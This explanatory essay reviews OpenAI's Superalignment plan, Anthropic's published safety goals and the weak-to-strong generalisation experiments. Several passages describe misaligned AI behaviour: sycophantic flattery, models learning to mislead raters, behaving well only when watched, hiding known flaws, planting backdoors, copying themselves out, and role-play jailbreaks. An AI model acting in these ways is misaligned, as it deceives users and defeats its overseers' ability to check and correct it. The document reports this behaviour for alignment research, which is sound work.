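# Developers' Published Alignment Plans and What Became of Them

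## What a published alignment plan contains and how to check it

An alignment plan explains how a company that builds AI systems intends to keep them doing what people want as they grow more capable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published plans with dates attached, and Google DeepMind and other developers have also published plans. The law mostly doesn't require them to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. A company that misses its own target therefore risks little beyond embarrassment, and outsiders have to work out what became of a plan from whatever the company and its critics make public.

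Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It differs from capability, because a system may be able to write a correct program and still write one that merely passes the tests people are likely to run. People disagree about whether the intentions that count should be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, but the technical plans deal mostly with how to make a system follow anybody's intentions reliably.

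The most ambitious plans concern superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Plans also often refer to compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Alignment researchers need compute for their experiments and compete for it with the teams that build and sell products.

### Why human feedback may not be enough

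Most plans start from the limits of one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the most common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. The engineers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

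All of this depends on the raters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters who cannot follow an answer may mark it down even if it is correct, and may reward a wrong answer that looks convincing. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concludes that people will not be able to supervise superintelligent systems much smarter than themselves, so techniques that depend on human supervision will stop working. Researchers call the methods meant to solve this problem scalable oversight. These methods usually use AI assistance to judge work that people cannot easily judge alone.

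Training can also make a modest bias much larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of models to endorse what a user already believes, even when it is false. In an idealised form of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to p(y)·e^(βr(y)), where p(y) is the answer's probability before training, r(y) is its score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, which means that raters pick the agreeing one about 73% of the time. At β = 1 the share of agreeing answers becomes 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. At β = 2 it is 76%. The shift is small where the model almost always gives the same kind of answer before training, so the danger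 is greatest where its answers are mixed. In the paper's experiments, score gaps of this sort were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its main model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and the users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

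There is weaker evidence that paid raters produce the same effect as ordinary users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long story. RLHF barely improved the answers, yet in one setup the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in the study's code. It had cut the stories so short that the model could not have found the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, and the reward model never saw the story. When they fixed these faults in that setup and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the apparent cheating vanished. They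 did not repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly ordinary RLHF brings it out.

The worry does not apply to a large class of tasks. A proof checker or software tests can score an answer without human opinion, provided the check captures what people want. But alignment plans depend on questions for which no such checker exists, such as whether a research proposal is sound or whether a system is concealing something.

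### The parts of a plan

A complete plan would have seven parts: a target, a technical route to it, milestones, resources, a deadline, a test of success and a condition for stopping. Few plans have them all. OpenAI's 2023 announcement had a target (aligning superintelligence), an outline of a route, a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, and a deadline of four years. A footnote gave the test of success, which was that the evidence must convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. The announcement gave no condition under which OpenAI would stop building more capable systems if the research fell behind.

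If a plan has no test for success, the company can declare success whenever it likes. Without milestones, nobody can tell in the second year whether the fourth-year target is still within reach. A plan with no condition for stopping does nothing to slow capability research, however badly the alignment research goes.

The statements in a plan also differ in how firmly they bind the company. A hope binds it least, because nothing that happens later could count as breaking it. For example, OpenAI hoped that if it fell short of high confidence in its solutions, its findings would still let the company and the wider community "plan appropriately".

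A public goal is more definite. It names something to achieve, often by a date, while the company keeps the right to revise it. The clearest examples are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In February 2026, Anthropic described them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it would openly grade itself, and it was still using the phrase in August. Such a goal can fail because the company misses the date or quietly rewords the goal. Anthropic (2026) warns in the roadmap that the goals may change, and promises to try not to weaken one merely because it could not deliver. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the penalty for falling short is that it would "reflect poorly" on the company.

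A company that pledges resources, such as money, staff or compute, is promising an input to research. The resources may never arrive, or may arrive too late to be useful. Even if they arrive in full, the research may fail, so a company can keep its pledge without solving the problem. A pledge of a percentage of compute also means little until the company says what it is a percentage of and over what period.

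A conditional commitment is a promise to act, for example to pause training, if a stated condition is met. In 2025 Anthropic still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It has since partly replaced that promise with dated goals. A conditional commitment can go untested for years. It fails if the condition is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been met, if the company judges itself too leniently, or if the company rewrites the promise before the condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with the evaluation group METR, never thought such commitments needed to be ironclad. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he explains that they were supposed to work as a forcing function, because a company that has publicly said what safeguards it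 needs will hurry to build them to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. This works only if somebody notices the failure.

### Five verdicts

Five labels cover what can become of a promise once its time has come.

- Kept: the developer did what it said, by the date it gave.
- Late: the developer did it after the date first published, even if it met a revised date.
- Changed: the developer altered the substance of the promise, whether to narrow it or to strengthen it, and pursued the new version.
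- Dropped: the developer gave the promise up, openly or in silence, and put nothing equivalent in its place.
- Cannot be checked: the wording is too loose, or the facts too private, for an outsider to decide.

A promise due after December 2026 has no verdict yet, unless the developer has already changed or dropped it. The labels describe what happened to each promise and don't measure safety, since a developer can keep an easy promise that helps nobody or drop a poor one for good reasons.

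### A small case: Anthropic's goal on data retention

Data retention means storing customers' prompts and the model's answers for some period. Many of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company kept neither. This protects confidential material but makes misuse harder to detect, because an attacker can spread a harmful project over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless.

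On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal on the subject, due on April 1. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished or altered, preserves the text. In the summary, Anthropic said it would complete an internal analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The details committed it to less. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it was not doing so.

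| What Anthropic said it would do | What it did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a comprehensive internal report by April 1 | Finished the report on March 29 | Kept as to the date; the report's quality cannot be checked |
| Within six weeks, publish a new goal or announce that there would be none | Announced on May 5 that there would be none, ahead of its stated limit of May 11 | Kept |
| Set new roadmap goals based on the report | Set none | Dropped |

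Anthropic gave itself an overall grade of "Completed". That is fair given the guarded wording, although a promise to do something or announce that you won't can be broken only by saying nothing. The third row is debatable, since the details qualified the summary. Still, someone who read only the summary in February would have expected new goals by the summer.

The company said it set none because it had already begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and its internal processes would push the work along without a public date. From June 9, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable class of models, starting with Claude Fable 5, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Banks, law firms and health companies objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft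 had restricted its own staff's use of the models. By early September the company had a redesign. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers may hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts while automated systems scan it for misuse. Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page that lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers until the new system is ready.

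The company dropped the public goal but still changed its practice. Without the goal, outsiders no longer had a date or a stated standard by which to judge the change.

### How far to trust the evidence

Almost every fact in the data-retention case comes from Anthropic, which chose the goal, wrote the report, described the report as comprehensive and marked the goal complete. No outsider has published an assessment of the report. Developers usually set their own goals, measure their own progress and judge whether they have succeeded. Much the same is true of the alignment assessments they usually report when they release a model, which test whether the model shows misaligned behaviour.

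Company statements are still good evidence of what a company promised and when, especially where it keeps old versions. Anthropic's change log even records the correction of a mistyped deadline. But its public roadmap is redacted, and only employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, receive the full version. Statements that damage the company are more credible than flattering ones. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it overrode its own testers in April 2025, so the admission is probably true. A claim that a safeguard works well needs support from data or code that others can examine. Wen and colleagues published their code, which let Fluri and colleagues find the faults in it.

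Anonymous accounts in the press can reveal information that companies do not publish, such as how much compute a team really received. Readers do not know who the source is, though the reporter normally does. The source may have left after a quarrel or seen only part of the company. An account is stronger when several people separately describe the same event, though they may all be repeating one office rumour. A company's refusal to comment does not show whether the account is true.

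Witnesses in court testify under oath and risk prosecution if they lie. Opposing lawyers can cross-examine them, and a lawsuit may bring out emails and contracts written before anyone expected a dispute. Those documents are often better evidence than a recollection several years old. But lawyers ask what helps them win, which may have little to do with whether an alignment plan was sound, and the witnesses are frequently parties to the dispute.

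Outside audits could in principle settle most of these questions. The term "audit" is broader, though. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, including reviews that a company carries out on itself. The value of an independent audit depends on the auditor's access and freedom to publish, and on who chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic has made some progress on the choice of reviewer. According to the change log of its scaling policy, since April 29, 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which regularly describe the dangers its models pose, and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Funding and access are still unsettled. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support both and protect evaluators' independence.

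## OpenAI's four-year plan for superintelligence, 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI had worked out most of the ideas behind Superalignment a year before it announced the project. On August 24, 2022, three months before releasing ChatGPT, it published *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike led the company's alignment team and later became the main public advocate of the 2023 plan. The 2022 plan described three pillars of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. It set no deadline and promised no particular amount of compute.

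### Three pillars in 2022

OpenAI already relied on the first pillar, RLHF, and had used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger without this training. The training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Still, Leike and his co-authors did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, because raters have to understand what they are rating.

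The second pillar addressed that limit. A person may be unable to find every flaw in a large program, but can often confirm a flaw that an AI assistant points out. OpenAI had trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The researchers hoped to extend this approach through recursive reward modelling. People use an AI assistant to judge a task they could not judge alone, and their judgements train a more capable system, which then helps them judge something harder.

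The third and most ambitious pillar was to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find, so it planned to use the system in the search. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. The plan depended on OpenAI's belief that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI also planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful for the work.

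OpenAI acknowledged that it was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, which means good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs. More seriously, it admitted that the least capable system that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. In that case, OpenAI would not get much help with alignment from its own systems.

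### The plan of July 2023

After ChatGPT's success, RLHF became a large product effort. In episode 24 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, Leike said that other teams at OpenAI had taken over the alignment of current models, and that probably more than a hundred people were involved. His own group continued to work on problems that had not yet arisen. It became the core of the Superalignment team, which he led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist.

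By the time OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, the third pillar had become the whole strategy. The stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would run it at great scale on the fifth of its compute that it had pledged, and use it to align stronger systems. AI-assisted evaluation became part of one supporting task, and the two areas that OpenAI had neglected in 2022 became another.

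Leike saw his job as making a capable model trustworthy enough for alignment research. He assumed that others would build such a model whatever his team did. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that his team's job was not to train a system that was very good at machine learning research.

He also expected to hand over work task by task, rather than replace one employee after another, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

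The compute was for running many copies. The team had about 20 people, and Leike thought it was unlikely to grow past 100 within the four years, but with enough chips it might supervise the equivalent of millions of workers.

The first automated researchers would work out how to align the next model, which Leike called GPT-N+1, rather than superintelligence. That model would then help to align its own successor. People would need to trust each new model enough to let it do the next round of research. Leike did not know what the final solution would look like. He hoped it might include formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, and he expected it to be very different from the methods then in use.

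### The three supporting tasks

The first supporting task was to develop a training method that would work where people struggle to judge the answers. Leike worried that a model might learn to avoid only the mistakes that raters notice, when the developers wanted it to avoid all mistakes. Both behaviors fit the training data equally well. Scalable oversight reduces this problem by helping raters notice more mistakes.

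People cannot check everything, even with AI's help, so OpenAI also wanted to understand generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on cases outside its training. In one experiment, researchers would split a set of questions into easy ones, which a small model gets right, and hard ones, then train a large model only on the easy questions and test it on the hard ones. Leike had warned in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that developers who rely on generalisation instead of evaluation are "flying blind", but by July 2023 he thought researchers might come to understand it well enough to use it.

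The team also needed to know whether its oversight worked on questions with no answer key. Leike described two measurements to AXRP:

- **Planted flaws.** Researchers take an answer, add a subtle flaw to a copy, and show people one of the two at random. They compare how often people find the flaw with and without AI help. Nobody needs to know the perfect answer, because the researchers know which version they spoiled.
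- **The discriminator-critique gap.** Researchers train a model to tell sound answers from flawed ones, and ask a version of the same model to describe the flaws in words. Suppose the first detects 90% of the flaws and the second mentions only 60%. The model then holds information about flaws that it is not reporting.

When OpenAI measured this gap, it was surprisingly small. But it did not shrink as models grew, which Leike found worrying.

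The second supporting task, validation, was meant to catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching. A developer learns little from a test that the model was trained to pass, so Leike wanted to keep some checks out of training. The company would automate the search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, such as the role-playing prompts that got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help with requests it normally refused.

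Other tools would look inside the model. In a first attempt at automated interpretability, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in the much older GPT-2. One neuron, for example, responded to text about Canada. OpenAI then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Most of the explanations were not good, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Still, the method covered every neuron in a model, which people working by hand had never tried to do. Leike added that if such tools found signs of deception, developers should not simply train the signs away, because doing so would probably make the tools useless.

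Tests may find no problems because they can't detect them, so for the third supporting task researchers would train a misaligned model on purpose and see whether their methods caught it. Leike wanted to give such models harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. Training a model to copy itself out of the company's computers would be reckless, since it might succeed. He compared the exercise to hiring someone to break into your building and steal a fake object.

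The team wanted to learn how much help a model needs before it can deceive consistently enough to pass the tests, and did not plan to repair these models. The method is limited because researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of, and deception that emerged by itself during training might look different.

### The deadline and the test of success

The four-year deadline, July 2027, is still ahead as of December 2026, though OpenAI closed the team in 2024. Leike told AXRP that the deadline was for solving the core technical problem of aligning a superintelligence, and that the automated researcher was only a means to this. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that the remaining work was mostly engineering, and to have that system mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI left these milestones out of its announcement, so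 they are better read as Leike's expectations than as company promises.

He picked four years as an ambitious target that the team might meet and that would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. If models were too weak to do research by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

OpenAI's test of success was whether it could convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike's reason was that people easily convince themselves they have done well at something they care about. He told 80,000 Hours that outside experts and auditors should be able to examine the data and code. This is a better test than the company's own opinion, but OpenAI did not explain who would speak for the community or how much dissent would be acceptable. Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how hard the problem was and which research was promising, so some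 of them would probably have disputed any claim of success.

Leike was even vaguer about what would happen if the team failed. He said on AXRP that the team would have to tell the public, and on 80,000 Hours that if capabilities ran far ahead of alignment, the leading companies would have to come together and perhaps slow down. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, passed on a listener's suggestion that OpenAI promise not to deploy systems above some capability level without broad scientific agreement that they were aligned. Leike replied that the world would not let companies build something catastrophically dangerous, but did not make the promise.

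### Aiming for a human-level system

Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave 15%, but that was for the team succeeding within four years, a stricter test. Leike was confident partly because RLHF had worked well on language models and because those models already contain a lot of information about what people value. He also thought the team had set itself a much easier problem than the one it seemed to face.

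He had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and suspected that nobody alive could do it. An automated researcher could be worse than people at most things. It would need little knowledge of biology or physics, no long-term goals and no lasting memory, and developers could keep it off the internet. It could also be inefficient. The alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system safe, matters less for an internal research tool than for a chatbot, which may lose customers to less careful rivals if its tax is high.

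Filan was not sure the problem was that much easier. An automated researcher would have to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment very well, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already trust it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, similarly thought that good alignment research needs a general ability to find paths to goals, and that a system with this ability would also look for ways to gain power.

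Leike answered that nobody knows in what order AI systems will acquire their skills. Developers can measure how well a model deceives people, or how close it is to being able to copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helps researchers. If a model becomes helpful before it gains those dangerous abilities, developers can use it in the meantime. For example, he said, a system that only proves theorems would speed up some alignment research, and an ordinary program could check every proof. More generally, people could give the AI small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a finished paper, and reward it for each step instead of waiting years to see how the research turned out.

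Filan pointed out that small tasks fit poorly with automating 99.9% of the work, since much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to do next. Leike thought that developers could put the broader aims in the system's instructions. That may be enough to get useful suggestions, but developers would still have to decide whether to trust them. In the December 2022 essay, Leike had written that choosing better projects could make alignment work much more effective, and that this was the part he would least like to entrust to a model he was unsure of. But if people keep a tenth of the work, output can grow at most tenfold. To get the gains of 100 or 1,000 times that made the plan attractive, they would have to hand over the decisions that require the most trust.

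Experiments with automated researchers in 2025 and 2026 have begun to test the first step, but there is much less evidence about what happens once AI passes human level. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. In the introduction to a June 2026 interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, Reed reports that Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but that compelling evidence is missing for the stage beyond human level.

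### Is research easier to check than to do?

People can supervise a thousandfold increase in research only if checking it takes far less effort than doing it. Leike argued that most things are much easier to check than to do. It is easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and employers can judge their staff without doing their jobs. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

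His best evidence came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes its authors at least 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers separately, they still agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the reviewers did modestly better than chance. They may also share the same blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

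Leike knew of exceptions to the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether somebody else has forged it. The exception that matters most is work by an author who is trying to deceive the reviewer. An AI system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that code is malicious cannot safely run it, and might find it quicker to rewrite it themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike stated at the outset that the principle is true of alignment research, but he conceded later in the post that his evidence from other fields strongly suggests this without establishing it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic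 research in general, including alignment research.

Filan raised a more specific problem, that researchers disagree about what good alignment research looks like. If people train an AI critic by rewarding critiques they find convincing, they may get a critic that merely sounds convincing, and they might then use it to train another with the same fault. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things the team had to figure out. He proposed measuring it with the deliberately deceptive models. He doubted that experts could be relied on to check the results, because they are few, expensive and sometimes wrong. Help from AI did not make up for a lack of knowledge in some early experiments, where people who could not program tried to find bugs with an assistant but did not know what to ask it.

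A model may also be right without being able to explain why. Leike's rule was to discard such work, even if that meant using a slower method that people could check. The rule also protects against deceptive work, provided that people notice the evidence is missing. He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else. That is a good reply to people who would rather leave the research to humans, but it does not show that the plan would work. Human colleagues are also less likely than a misaligned AI to hide flaws on purpose.

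### Speeding up capabilities as well

Most alignment research is ordinary machine learning, as Leike acknowledged. Researchers look at data, write code, train models and study the results. A system that automates this work can also be used to build more capable AI, and might begin recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Alignment would then have to advance as fast as capabilities.

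Leike thought that companies would automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever his team did. The team could at least focus on questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. Automation would also let a company turn compute directly into alignment research, which until then had depended on a few skilled people. He argued that it is easier to ask for more chips than to ask colleagues to stop work they are excited about.

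Leike also believed that automation would help alignment more than capabilities because the alignment community was smaller. That depends on how the gains are distributed. If there were 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, giving each group 10,000 virtual colleagues would bring the totals to 10,100 and 11,000, which are nearly equal. If automation instead made everyone ten times as productive, the groups would be equivalent to 1,000 and 10,000 researchers, and the ratio between them would not change. Management controlled how the company divided its compute, and Leike could only make his case to them, though he was fairly confident that they would listen to a good plan.

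Other critics, including the entrepreneur Liron Shapira in The Information that July, argued that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness AI. Leike told 80,000 Hours that a pause would be hard to coordinate, because if the leading companies all stopped, new ones would start up, and better chips would keep making it cheaper to train powerful models. He said he would welcome more time but wanted a plan that could succeed without it.

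## What the Superalignment team produced, July 2023 to mid-2024

The Superalignment team's main results appeared in four papers between December 2023 and July 2024. Three address the first supporting task of the 2023 plan, finding a training method for work that people struggle to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) measured how far a strong model can surpass a weak supervisor. The other two of these aimed to help human raters directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) trained a model to point out mistakes in code, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. The fourth paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), addresses the second task, validation, by searching for recognisable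 concepts inside GPT-4.

| Part of the 2023 plan | Published work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | McAleese and colleagues; Kirchner and colleagues | June and July 2024 |
| Generalisation | Burns and colleagues | December 2023 |
| Automated search for bad behaviour | None of the four papers | |
| Automated interpretability | Gao and colleagues | June 2024 |
| Stress test of the whole pipeline | None of the four papers | |

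OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, so only the weak-to-strong paper appeared while the team still existed.

### A weak model in place of a person

OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves, but in 2023 it had no such system to experiment on. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. The experiment needed no human raters, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how well the supervision worked.

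The large model might simply become a copy of its supervisor, because training pushes it to match the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. But it has already learned a great deal from the vast amount of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to show it which question to answer, without teaching it anything new.

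Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of questions. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had not been through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. While developing their methods, the researchers set aside GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets, which makes it less likely that they tuned the methods to fit the final tests.

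They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 84% and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.8. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers scores 1.

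PGR measures how much of a model's ability the supervision brought out, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% right. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%. The second case is more worrying for alignment because the supervision left more of the model's ability unused.

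### Language, chess and human preferences

The researchers tried three kinds of task. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's private data. This last task is the closest to real alignment work, since RLHF depends on this kind of reward model.

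| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
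| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added about 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by how much depended heavily on the task. On language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose as the student grew. On chess it fell, and some students with much weaker teachers played worse than the same model with no extra training. The researchers concluded from the weak result on reward modelling that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

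The paper's introduction says that in ordinary training on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level teacher, but the median for the smallest teacher and the largest student was only about 25%.

### Letting the student disagree

Part of the problem was that the students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which would otherwise be impossible. Where the gap between student and teacher was wide, the student often improved for a while and then got worse before it had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, and a real supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have them.

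Their remedy was the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own view. For each question x, training minimises

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", f_w(x) is the teacher's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. Because the datasets were balanced, the researchers set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch was rounded to "yes". The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns mostly from the teacher's predictions at first, and its own answers count for more later.

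The formula amounts to training on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x). If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student further towards "yes", even though the teacher gave "no" the higher probability.

With this loss and a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on the language tasks. The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and it didn't help much when the gap between teacher and student was small. More fundamentally, the balancing step works only for questions with a few possible answers, and an automated alignment researcher would spend most of its time on work without a short list of possible answers.

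Under the 2023 plan, Leike had hoped to use each model to align a slightly stronger successor. The chess experiment with intermediate models is a small version of that idea. The smallest model did not supervise the largest directly but labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which did the same for the next. This worked well in chess, but in preliminary tests it brought only small gains on language and none on reward modelling, the task that mattered most.

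The team also tried the approach Leike had described to AXRP, training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. Training on easy chess puzzles improved models' average performance, but not their performance on hard puzzles. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally raised accuracy.

### How close the analogy is

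Burns and colleagues were open about two ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem.

One difference is how easily the student can imitate its teacher. A future model that has read most of what people have written will be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people train it, it may learn to give the answer its human rater would give, even when it could give a better one. The models in the experiments were poor at predicting the mistakes of smaller models, and the largest students copied fewer of them than the small ones did. To test how much this mattered, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

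That test is extreme because it gives the student the teacher's answer, but it shows that the good results relied on the teacher's errors being hard to copy. A simpler experiment supported this. When the researchers flipped labels at random, students did much better than the labels they had learned from, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When a student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, it barely improved. People's errors are often systematic (raters tend to reward agreement, for example), so they may be closer to the kind a student can reproduce.

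The other difference is that the GPT-4 family's pretraining data probably included human discussions of many of the test questions, which may have made the right answers easy to bring out. Knowledge beyond the human level won't appear in training text in the same way. The photograph experiment partly addresses this worry, because its student models were pretrained without labels and still recovered around half of the gap.

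The researchers also measured how accurate a weakly supervised reward model was, but did not train another model against it. That step makes RLHF risky because it tends to expose the reward model's errors. They listed assumptions that a plan built on their method would need, including that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals and so does not try to deceive, that models only moderately above human level can automate alignment research, and that those models will exist for long enough to finish that research. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily true, and they said they had no complete answer to what would convince them that the whole problem had been solved.

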